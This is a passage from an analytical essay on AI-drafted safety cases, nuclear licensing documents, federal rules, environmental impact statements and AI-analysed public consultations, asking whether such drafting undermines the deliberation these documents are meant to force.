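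Outsourcing still did damage of its own. Staff who hadn't worked through the hazards themselves were badly placed to notice how much of the analysis was missing. Outsourcing also made the complacency worse. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave said one of the ministry's "big mistakes" was to assume it could relax once the original manufacturer had the safety case. Outsourcing also left the crews at Kinloss out of the work, although they might not have raised the alarm either, because the Nimrod fleet had leaked fuel since the 1970s and people had come to treat leaks as normal.

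Complacency probably mattered more than outsourcing, since it affected the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ alike. Outsourcing made the complacency harder to correct, because each organisation could believe that another had done the thinking. Evidence from one accident isn't enough to separate the two causes reliably.

The Nimrod safety case was badly wrong, so it is also an imperfect example of the objection that nobody understands a document even if it is right. If BAE Systems had written an excellent safety case and the ministry had done what it recommended, XV230 would probably have survived, though the ministry's staff might have learned very little. But somebody has to notice when a safety case is wrong, and people who don't understand the system usually can't.

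### Why a risk case should be home-grown

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry bring the work back in-house and rename the documents "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. His six principles are that a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate to the risk, easy to understand and "document-lite".

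The principles addressed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and to give the safety cases a "thud factor". The writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never seen the aircraft or vehicle in question, and their secretaries had prepared a few of the safety cases.

A good language model could fix many of these faults. It can cut a 600-page safety case to 30 pages, put it into plain English, move the catastrophic hazards to the front and answer a mechanic's questions about it in the hangar. (It can also produce 600 pages of padding in an afternoon, so being document-lite would take some discipline.)

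Being home-grown is different, because it depends on who did the work. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in drawing up the risk case and keeping it up to date. Mechanics know about leaking couplings that nobody has written up, which a model can't learn about from the files. They also have to control the risk every day. Those who helped work out why a small leak near a hot duct could destroy the aircraft have a better reason to report one than those who were only given a rule about leaks.

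Haddon-Cave accepts that organisations will sometimes outsource, but he told an oil industry conference in 2013 that they must then remain an "intelligent customer", one who knows enough to judge the work and ask awkward questions. Companies that have AI draft their safety documents face the same demand, and it is in one way harder to meet because there may be nobody to question who has thought about the system, as a contractor's engineers at least would have.

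### What the nuclear industry has tried by late 2026

American companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a commercial reactor. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application. By that July, the national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Idaho had announced plans with Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Atomic Canyon to speed up licensing (American Nuclear Society, *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*, 2025). The Department of Energy is funding the Idaho laboratory's work with Microsoft on applications (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025).

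Microsoft offers a tool that drafts permitting documents from past applications and project data, "ready for human review and refinement". The reactor maker Westinghouse trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data and advertises it for licensing support. Microsoft says the power company Southern Nuclear uses agents built with Copilot in its engineering and licensing work.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed public trial. A team at Idaho used an early version of Microsoft's tool to draft the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which gives a general description of the plant and site and an overview of the safety case. The plant was a test facility for small reactors, which for this exercise held a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The laboratory's experts found the chapter an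 acceptable first draft, though the team wanted better technical precision and traceability. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was the best available on the laboratory's government cloud, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial of a tool from another start-up, Everstar. The tool converted an existing preliminary safety analysis, also for a generic gas-cooled reactor, into part of an application to the commission. It also listed information that the application would need but the analysis lacked. The converted part was chapter 5, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), and an expert reviewer found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that others will correct.

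The commission also uses AI. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports remarks by Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, proposes an AI-aided system for the commission's questions to applicants. Some questions would go through a lightweight route, and the rest would be formal requests.

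| Source | Saving | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25 to 75 per cent of the cost of compiling documents | The company's estimate for its own product |
| Sinha Roy and colleagues | About 50 per cent of the effort | Experts' expectation after reviewing one chapter |
| Department of Energy | One day instead of four to six weeks | One 208-page draft, compared with a team's typical time |
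| Dave | 65 per cent of the time and up to 77 per cent of the labour | Projection for a proposed system |
| Graham | Months off licensing reviews | Statement by a commission official |

Only the Department of Energy's figure comes from timing a draft, and the one day doesn't include the expert's check. Suppose a team normally takes five weeks to write a chapter and one more to check it. If a model writes the chapter in a day, the engineers will be reading it for the first time and might need three weeks to check it properly. That still saves about half the time. If they check it in two days, they save far more, but it's doubtful that they understand the chapter.

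AI has spread faster in plants that already operate. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for American nuclear plants, developed with industry bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). AI assistance has been offered to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted by Slashdot in *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Plants that accept an assistant may not let it write safety analyses.

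In October 2026 the commission finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors, Newsroom America reports. This should make conversions like Everstar's more useful, because more applicants will start from an analysis they wrote for somebody else.

### Guerra and Khlaaf's objection

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that all this misunderstands what licensing is for. In their view, the documents serve a more basic purpose, "that those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". Licensing makes a company reason about what could go wrong, weigh one design against another and explain why the plant is safe, and the documents record that reasoning. Guerra and Khlaaf cite the British nuclear regulator's principle that the company running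 a site must "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards".

Safety engineers warned against treating the document as the goal of a safety case long before language models could write reports. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whom Haddon-Cave quotes, called this "the biggest bear-trap".

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which Guerra and Khlaaf discuss for other reasons, illustrates their point better than the Nimrod does. After a series of minor equipment failures, operators who lacked the information and training to diagnose the problem deliberately suspended their most essential safety system, and part of the core melted. Four years earlier, a federal study had estimated that this type of accident was among the most probable. The experts' analysis was therefore broadly right, but it didn't help the operators. However, the operators also had poor instruments,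 and they might not have done better even if the plant's own engineers had written its whole safety report, because licensing engineers who learn from writing must still pass on what they learn.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that AI drafts will contain errors, but their evidence for this is out of date. They cite a test of short factual questions in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half correctly, and a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent. Current models are far better. Their argument about understanding doesn't depend on how good the models are, but they have no measurements of what engineers know after drafting with or without AI. Their conclusion that AI cannot support the aims of licensing at all goes too far, because an engineer could use a model to compare ten designs instead of two.

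### Do the engineers still review the drafts?

Supporters of AI drafting reply that people remain in charge. The Department of Energy sums up its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". If the experts have designed the reactor, analysed its possible accidents and then read the draft closely, they should understand the reactor about as well as experts did when they wrote the documents themselves.

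The final review of a safety case can fail, as it did with the Nimrod. The project team and QinetiQ both had the job of checking BAE's reports, and neither did it properly. Reviewers of AI drafts are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it is hard to stay suspicious of a tool that has been right for 200 pages. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 literature review for NASA by Graydon and Lehman, who found no study of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work.

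Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a reviewer can check each hazard in the draft but has to think independently to notice a missing one. Graydon and Lehman doubt that a model trained on past safety arguments will find new reasons why such arguments might fail. Recent models may well be better at this than they expected, and Everstar's tool found gaps in the information it received. But an engineer who trusts the tool to find gaps has less reason to look for them.

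The nuclear industry has advantages that the Nimrod team lacked. Its licensing staff must hold demanding qualifications, and the commission reviews applications separately from the companies that submit them. These protections weaken if each side leaves more of the reading to software. The Department of Energy's partners plan to have a "reviewing agent" check AI-written documents against the commission's guidance before submission, and the commission already uses AI in its reviews. A draft could then pass from one model to another while people at each stage assume that those at another stage have read it closely, as BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team did with the Nimrod safety case.

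It is also unclear how much less people learn from carefully reviewing a text than from writing it. In the experiments described earlier, the benefit of generating a text almost disappeared above 900 words, and Everstar's chapter was 208 pages long.

### Which parts of an application carry the reasoning?

The other reply, that much of an application is routine, is surely true. Population tables, weather records, lists of standards and permits, and cross-references fill many pages, and an engineer learns almost nothing from copying them into the required format. Everstar's conversion is largely routine too, as long as people did the original safety analysis and still understand it. If a model also wrote the original, converting it adds a second document that nobody has thought through.

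Plant descriptions, which made up most of the chapter in the Idaho trial, are harder to classify. They look routine, but writing one may expose a hazard. The Nimrod's fatal hazard came from its layout, with fuel and a very hot duct in the same bay and no extinguisher. An engineer who had to describe that bay in detail might have stopped to ask what would happen if the fuel leaked. A model might also identify that question, and would probably check the other bays faster than an engineer. It would then matter whether the question was flagged for the engineers or answered in the text without alerting them.

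Most of the reasoning is in the parts where engineers choose which accidents to analyse, which equipment must keep working during them, how much to trust a calculation and which operating limits the staff must never cross. These choices may take up few pages, but if a model makes them and an engineer approves them, the company can end up with a sound application that nobody there can defend.

A safety case is also more useful when it is written early, while the design is easy to change. The Nimrod's came some 30 years after the design, so its writers could only recommend changes to an old aircraft. A new reactor still exists mostly as drawings, so an engineer who struggles to explain why a single cooling pump is enough can add a second one cheaply. If a model writes a fluent explanation after the designers have finished, no engineer has to struggle with it, and the design may keep its single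 pump.

AI could also strengthen this link between analysis and design. Sinha Roy and colleagues want safety documents to draw on a single store of design data and change as the reactor changes. An engineer who moved a pipe could then see within minutes, rather than months later, which safety claims no longer held. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases sat on shelves once the consultants had finished, and such a system might prevent that. It would also serve the formative function better than having AI draft whole chapters, because it would give engineers more to think about.

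Even if a company's engineers do all their own thinking, regulators can no longer tell from its application that it understands its reactor, because a company that doesn't can now submit an equally good one. Inspectors can still check by questioning its engineers in person about a failure the application doesn't cover, but that would use up some of the months AI has saved.

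## US federal rules and environmental reviews drafted with AI

Judges do much of the checking of US federal regulations, and few of them have any training in the subject, unlike the regulators who question a company applying to build a reactor. The judges depend heavily on the agency's written reasons, which the agency can now get from a language model.

### How an agency writes a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposal, invites public comment and then publishes a final rule with a detailed justification. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* points out that an agency that wants to repeal a rule must go through the same steps and explain why it has changed its mind.

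A lot of the thinking has to happen before the public sees anything. Typically, a team of engineers, economists and lawyers works out what the rule should require, then drafts the regulation itself, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, and a preamble, usually much longer, that justifies it. Senior officials then clear the draft, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it if the rule is significant. The agency publishes its proposal only after these steps.

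Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants airlines to carry an extra drug in their medical kits. To write the rule's preamble, its staff have to settle which law allows them to require this, how often passengers need the drug, why airlines don't carry it already and which cheaper options they considered. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which cover the FAA, burdensome rules should address a specific market failure or an instruction from Congress. The department currently values each life saved at more than $13 million, so a drug that costs airlines $27 million a year has to save about two people a year to be worth it on that measure. If an economist can find only one, the team has a reason to change the rule, look for other benefits or drop the idea.

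### Two theories of why courts demand reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this standard to the Transportation Department, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The department had decided that automatic belts would do little good, but it never explained why it didn't require airbags. The Court held that a rule is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress didn't intend or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

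Under hard look review, courts ask whether an agency examined the evidence and gave reasons for its decision. Judge Harold Leventhal, who coined the term, meant that the agency had to take a hard look at the problem. Over time, the term came to mean the court's hard look at the agency.

Defenders say that requiring agencies to justify their rules serves a formative function by making them deliberate. They argue that officials who must justify a rule to a sceptical outsider have to consult a wider range of staff and face evidence they would rather ignore. Critics reply that agencies often decide first and then have their lawyers write up respectable reasons. The political scientist Martin Shapiro said that "agencies can lie; this is mostly what they do these days." Some defenders accept that this happens but consider it exceptional.

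*A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) offers a theory that holds even if the critics are right. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that judges can't understand anything in the agency's explanation but can see roughly how much effort went into it. Judges can still learn from that effort, because an agency wouldn't go to so much trouble for a rule it hardly valued.

Stephenson illustrates this with a hypothetical rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work. The rule could save anywhere from 0 to 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. OSHA knows the true number, but the court doesn't. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, while the court would want at least 18. If OSHA issues the rule without an explanation, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives.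 The average is 16, so the court strikes the rule down.

Now suppose OSHA writes a long justification, which takes as much effort as OSHA would spend to save four more lives. OSHA would write it only if the rule saved at least 16 lives, so the court raises its estimate to 18 and upholds the rule.

If a language model cut the cost of the justification by 90 per cent, OSHA would write one for any rule that saves at least 12.4 lives. The court's best estimate of the lives saved would then fall to 16.2, which is too low to uphold the rule, so a judge who knows how OSHA writes its justifications should strike it down. Judges who don't know would uphold rules that don't deserve it.

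Stephenson similarly predicted that agencies that get better at writing justifications would gain only until the courts noticed and demanded more. That adjustment depends on a more impressive justification still taking more effort than a plain one. If a long justification takes no more effort than a short one, its length will not impress a judge.

The effort of writing reasons also discourages agencies from making rules. Critics call this "ossification" and blame the courts. In Stephenson's theory, this discouragement is partly the purpose of hard look review, because it screens out rules that the agency itself thinks are barely worth having. That screening would be lost if justifications took little effort to write.

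AI drafting can remove deliberation from rulemaking without leaving any sign in the text. If the FAA's staff do the analysis, argue about the cheaper options and then have a model write up their conclusions, most of the deliberation survives, although the length of the preamble no longer shows how much the agency cares. The deliberation is lost if the model supplies the analysis too. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment imagines the housing department making a rule this way. The public might find the process more open than usual, with a more detailed proposal and more individual replies to comments.

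Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest that courts could look at the political capital an agency has spent on a rule instead of the effort that went into its preamble. An agency head who defends a medical-kit rule before a hostile congressional committee has shown that she wants the rule, but she may not know why her staff rejected the cheaper kit.

Little data supports either theory. Stephenson's is a mathematical model with deliberately extreme assumptions, and the argument over deliberation relies mostly on scholars' readings of court cases. If the critics are right that lawyers usually write the reasons after the decision, there is less deliberation for AI to remove.

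### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. Attendees said the presenter told them Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, leaving staff to do the rest, and called most of the text in preambles "word salad".

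The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a later meeting that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting, and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, a process that can take months or years.

In the demonstration, the presenter had Gemini write a proposal on a topic from the audience. One employee recalled that the result seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself, which would mean Gemini had justified a rule that hadn't been written.

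Some staff worried that mistakes in safety rules would get people hurt. A former head of AI at the department compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. This objection is weaker now, because models have improved greatly since January 2025, when *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso 2025) found the reasoning in AI-drafted rules too cursory. A current model may well write a better preamble than an overworked team does. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees on net, including more than 100 lawyers, so its teams are probably overworked.

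Another employee complained that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product." That complaint will still apply however much the models improve, because proofreaders don't have to decide whether the extra drug is worth $27 million a year.

The phrase "word salad" is an example of what Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call redescription, in which an institution comes to treat a practice's most visible output as its whole purpose. The presenter had a point, since preambles contain plenty of boilerplate, but the preamble is also where the department would have had to explain why it wasn't simply requiring airbags.

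The rulemaking procedures that the department reissued in April 2026 add steps for the costliest rules, including an extra round of public notice for any that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year. The department acknowledged that the procedures might cause some delay but argued that better rules would outweigh it. An expensive rule drafted in 30 days may therefore spend far longer in the rest of the process, which at least gives people time to read it.

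### What has happened since January 2026

A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished FAA rule. The FAA has since published several proposals, including one on airline medical kits in August and one on firefighting aircraft in September. FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists their titles and dates but not how they were drafted, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI-drafted rule is among them.

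A more ambitious plan seems to have stalled. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It expected to save 93 per cent of working hours and allotted 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal. Early in 2026, Ascher and Lewis noted in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected flood of repeals had not appeared.

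Agencies use AI for narrower jobs. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. The Transportation Department uses AI to sort public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

The most relevant court ruling so far concerns grants rather than a regulation. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The fake studies appeared in notices inviting grant applications, and Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes them to AI. An employee could have caught them by looking up the citations, so the ruling offers little guidance for cases where an agency's AI-written reasons are accurate but nobody there has thought them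 through.

No court appears to have decided that question yet. Ascher and Lewis argue that such an agency would break the law, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies act only after "consideration" of the relevant material. They think approving a model's proposal after 12 minutes would abandon the duty to deliberate. GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warned at a July 2026 panel that judges may be unable to tell what steps a model took to reach its answer.

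A weakness in McFerran's argument is that judges can't observe an official's reasoning either. They normally review the written record and rarely let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision, so a polished AI preamble might pass. Judges do sometimes reject reasons as contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census. The evidence showed that the department had wanted the question before it looked for a reason. Prompts could supply similar evidence, for example if an official had typed "give me five reasons to repeal this rule".

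Agencies may also face weaker consequences for badly reasoned rules. In October 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may void a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court says they may not, an agency could lose a case over a badly reasoned rule and still apply it to most people, so it would have less reason to think hard before issuing the rule.

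### Is a model just another subordinate?

Dooling makes the best-developed case against AI drafting in *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025). Dooling argues that officials who have a legal duty to reason can violate it by letting someone else write their reasons, because people do much of their thinking while they write. Judges sometimes find that their initial view of a case won't "write", meaning that problems appear when they try to put it on paper. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling adds that regulators have a stronger legal duty than judges do to put their reasons in writing.

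Agency staff may draft a rule for the transportation secretary, because a rule is the work of the whole agency. Lobbyists, contractors and AI models may not, and Dooling doesn't think that editing their drafts is enough, because a busy official will be tempted to accept a draft's framing.

Ascher takes a more relaxed view in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Ascher quotes Dooling and accepts that staff who rely too heavily on models may lose analytical skill. But senior officials have always delegated work to fallible subordinates, and they manage the risk with clear instructions and careful review. Ascher thinks they can treat a model like a diligent law clerk or junior lawyer.

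The comparison works well for the most senior officials, because an assistant secretary who receives a 300-page draft on Friday afternoon learns equally little from it whether a lawyer or a model wrote it.

The argument works less well for junior staff. A junior lawyer who spends four months on the medical-kit rule learns why the team rejected the cheaper kit. She can explain this to the assistant secretary, answer an airline that objects and help defend the rule in court. The next rule takes her less time, and in ten years she may be reviewing other people's drafts. A model can also answer questions about its draft, but the careful review that Ascher relies on needs experienced reviewers, and many of them gained that experience by drafting. An agency that stops training drafters could take a decade to notice that it is short of experienced reviewers.

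Junior lawyers don't always learn much from drafting rules themselves. Some copy the last preamble and change the dates, and many tell their boss what the boss wants to hear. A lawyer who spends three weeks arguing with an AI model about a rule's costs might learn more.

Dooling's distinction between staff and outsiders is also hard to apply when staff use a model. If the lawyer has compared the options, chosen one and written a four-page outline of her reasons, a model that expands the outline to forty pages does little of her reasoning for her. A ban seems too strict in that case, but it is much more plausible when the model writes the first version of the reasons. The writing experiments described earlier support Dooling's view that people learn from composing, but they tested pupils and students, not regulators.

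In practice the two are closer than they sound. Ascher says agencies shouldn't use a model when checking its work would take as much effort as doing it themselves. A lawyer can check a model's analysis of whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check an analysis covering all of them. Ascher also says agencies shouldn't generate more text than their staff have time to evaluate. A department that followed this advice could use Gemini a great deal, but not to draft 80 to 90 per cent of a rule in 20 minutes. Ascher regards such plans with "extreme skepticism".

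### A law meant to make agencies think

Making officials think was a large part of the purpose of environmental impact statements, more so than for rules. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, an agency planning a major action such as a dam or a highway must first write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives if the action would significantly affect the environment. The agency may then proceed even if the statement predicts harm. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If writing the statement doesn't inform anyone at the agency, the law has failed in its main purpose, though the statement may still inform the public.

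Serge Taylor's book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined how environmental impact statements worked at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. In Taylor's account, the agencies had to bring in environmental specialists to write the statements, and the specialists then argued with the engineers from inside. They had some power because outside groups could challenge a weak statement in court, and those groups needed the information that the specialists put on the record. Taylor compared the system to science, where claims have to survive criticism.

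On this account, preparing a review shapes people's thinking in large part through the argument between the biologist and the engineer, rather than through the writing. A biologist who drafts with a model can still have that argument, but it won't happen if the model lets the agency do without a biologist.

Evidence that the statements changed decisions is mixed. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, reviewed the law's first 25 years. It concluded that the law had made agencies take environmental effects more seriously, but that agencies often began the review after effectively making the decision, and aimed for documents that would survive a lawsuit. James Watkins, a former energy secretary, told Congress that he was grateful for the law because without it his department might have been pushed into the wrong technology for making tritium,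 a material used in nuclear weapons. This is only one official's recollection.

In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane and colleagues compared the forecasts in 29 environmental impact statements with what later happened. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check properly. A prediction that "some erosion may occur" can hardly be wrong, and a person can write it without thinking much about the slope.

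These studies could also miss the law's largest effect. An engineer who knows that a statement will be required may move a road away from a wetland before drafting starts, and the finished document won't mention the route she avoided.

### Contractors, Seven County and AI

Environmental impact statements were already very long when language models arrived. The Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and that reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. In 2023 Congress limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices.

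Agencies often pay consultants to write environmental impact statements. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement. The 2023 law also lets a company that wants a permit prepare the statement itself, under the agency's supervision. As in corporate planning, decoupling here is older than AI. An agency that only signs what a consultant wrote would lose little understanding if AI wrote it instead, but it could lose the consultant's fieldwork, such as counting tortoises, which someone has to do in person.

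In May 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge these statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approved it had produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court ruled that the board should have said more about the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent and told judges to defer to agencies on what a statement should cover and in how much detail. It added that a flawed statement isn't enough to overturn a project's approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

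*Seven County* could improve the thinking behind environmental impact statements, because agencies that worry less about lawsuits can stop padding them and concentrate on the few effects that matter. But the specialists Taylor described had power partly because courts might throw out a bad statement. A biologist who warns an engineer that a judge might do so is now making a much weaker threat.

In April 2025 the president told agencies to make maximum use of technology in environmental reviews. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has been developing PermitAI for the Department of Energy, a set of tools built on a large library of past reviews that helps staff search old documents, handle comments and draft new text. To speed up reviews, the Interior Department also announced emergency procedures in April 2025 under which it would complete environmental impact statements for some energy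 projects in about 28 days, which leaves little time for fieldwork with or without AI.

Searching earlier environmental impact statements could make agencies think more. A biologist who can find out in ten minutes what forty statements predicted about pipelines and erosion can argue better with an engineer, especially if she can also find out what happened afterwards. Before there were searchable libraries of these statements, this would have taken her weeks, so she probably wouldn't have done it.

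Drafting is riskier, though the risk varies by chapter. Describing the existing soil, climate and wildlife is mostly routine once somebody has done the survey, but comparing the alternatives is not. The council's old regulations called this comparison "the heart" of the statement, because an official has to consider a different route, a smaller project or no project at all. A model can produce five alternatives and a sensible reason for rejecting each in a few minutes. The statement would probably satisfy a court after *Seven County*, even if nobody at the agency had seriously considered not building the road.

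Agencies could measure whether AI-drafted statements still influence projects by recording each project's design when the review starts and again at approval, and noting which changes came out of the review. If projects with AI-drafted statements changed as often and as much as the others, the drafting would have done little harm to the law's purpose. If they almost never changed, even accurate statements would no longer be informing the people who build the projects.

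## Public consultations read, summarised or simulated by AI

Before governments finalise a policy, they often ask the public to comment on it. The public does most of the writing, so officials can learn only by reading the comments. AI can now write the comments, read them or do both.

### What officials and participants get from a consultation

In December 2024 the Scottish Government began consulting on how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

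Officials can learn facts from consultation replies. A nurse might write that she treats a botched filler most Mondays, because clients have the work done at weekend parties. Officials can also learn of opposition, for example if hundreds of beauticians object to a licence fee. Reading the replies has a formative function too, because an official who reads a few hundred of them gets to know the trade. Months later, when a lawyer asks whether a clause would cover a beautician who works from her car, the official may have a good idea of the answer.

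Participants in a consultation get a say in the decision and some practice in making claims that others can answer. A beautician who says that a fee would ruin her, for example, has to explain why. If the fee is introduced anyway, she may accept it more readily because she thinks somebody considered her argument. She gets much less from taking part if the minister had already decided, which does happen.

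### 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). About 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by broadband companies, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Another 7.7 million, which supported the rules, apparently came from one college student in California.

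The FCC said in its defence that it weighs the substance of comments and doesn't count them. On this view, millions of copies of the same comment are mainly a nuisance for whoever runs the website. The attorney general, Letitia James, saw a much greater harm. WBFO (2021) quotes her as saying that "Americans' voices are being drowned out", and that marketing companies had lured people with freebies and then used their identities.

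Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the case to show that people never had to agree on what comments were for. A comment a person wrote gave the agency both an argument and evidence that a citizen cared enough to write, whereas a script can supply the argument without any citizen writing.

The FCC was right that a rulemaking isn't a vote, but the broadband companies paid for 8.5 million comments, presumably because they expected the numbers to influence somebody. Neither account of what the agency gets from comments covers the harm to people whose names appeared under opinions they had never expressed.

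### How Consult sorts responses

The British government runs 500 to 600 consultations a year, and its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to analyse the replies. Consult goes through all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. A language model then assigns themes to each answer. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them open the original answers.

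*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Scottish consultation, Consult's first live use. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned to the answers and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of answers. The average F1 score was 0.76. This score combines the share of the official's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the official keeps both and adds C, the score for that answer is 0.8.

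Makinson and colleagues say the disagreements had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked, which seems a little generous. On their example question, Consult's most common theme was A, with 318 answers against 277 for B. After the officials' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. No theme moved more than one place, but the corrections would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main point.

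Consult was also poor at identifying answers that fitted none of the themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added the label, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of these weren't errors by Consult, because officials also used "Other" for general negativity and sometimes by mistake. They later thought the longer list of themes Consult had first produced would have covered most of these answers.

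### Do people agree with the tool because they saw its answer first?

Later results look better. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

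This doesn't quite follow, because the reviewers all started from Consult's answer and changed what they disagreed with. They left 73 per cent of answers unchanged. If two reviewers each did that independently, they would both leave the same answer unchanged only about 53 per cent of the time, and would otherwise match only when they made the same correction. Two people who edit the same draft will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is mediocre.

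The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's tool had an F1 score of 0.75 against themes people assigned without seeing its answer, and 0.93 against themes people produced by correcting its answer. The two tests used different consultations, so automation bias may explain only part of the gap.

The UK government's press release about Consult's work for the Independent Water Commission, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, makes another uneven comparison. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one. The F1 scores in the notes are a fairer comparison, at 0.79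 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between the groups.

The tools still seem about as accurate as people, who disagree a lot about what an answer means. These tests date from 2025, and today's models are better. So the objection that AI will misreport what the public said is fairly weak for ordinary sorting of answers, as long as officials check the list of themes.

### How much time the tools save

In Greater Cambridge, a tool called PlanAI cut the time to analyse responses to a local plan from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports time savings of around 90 per cent at five other planning authorities, though some of them spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the output was usable.

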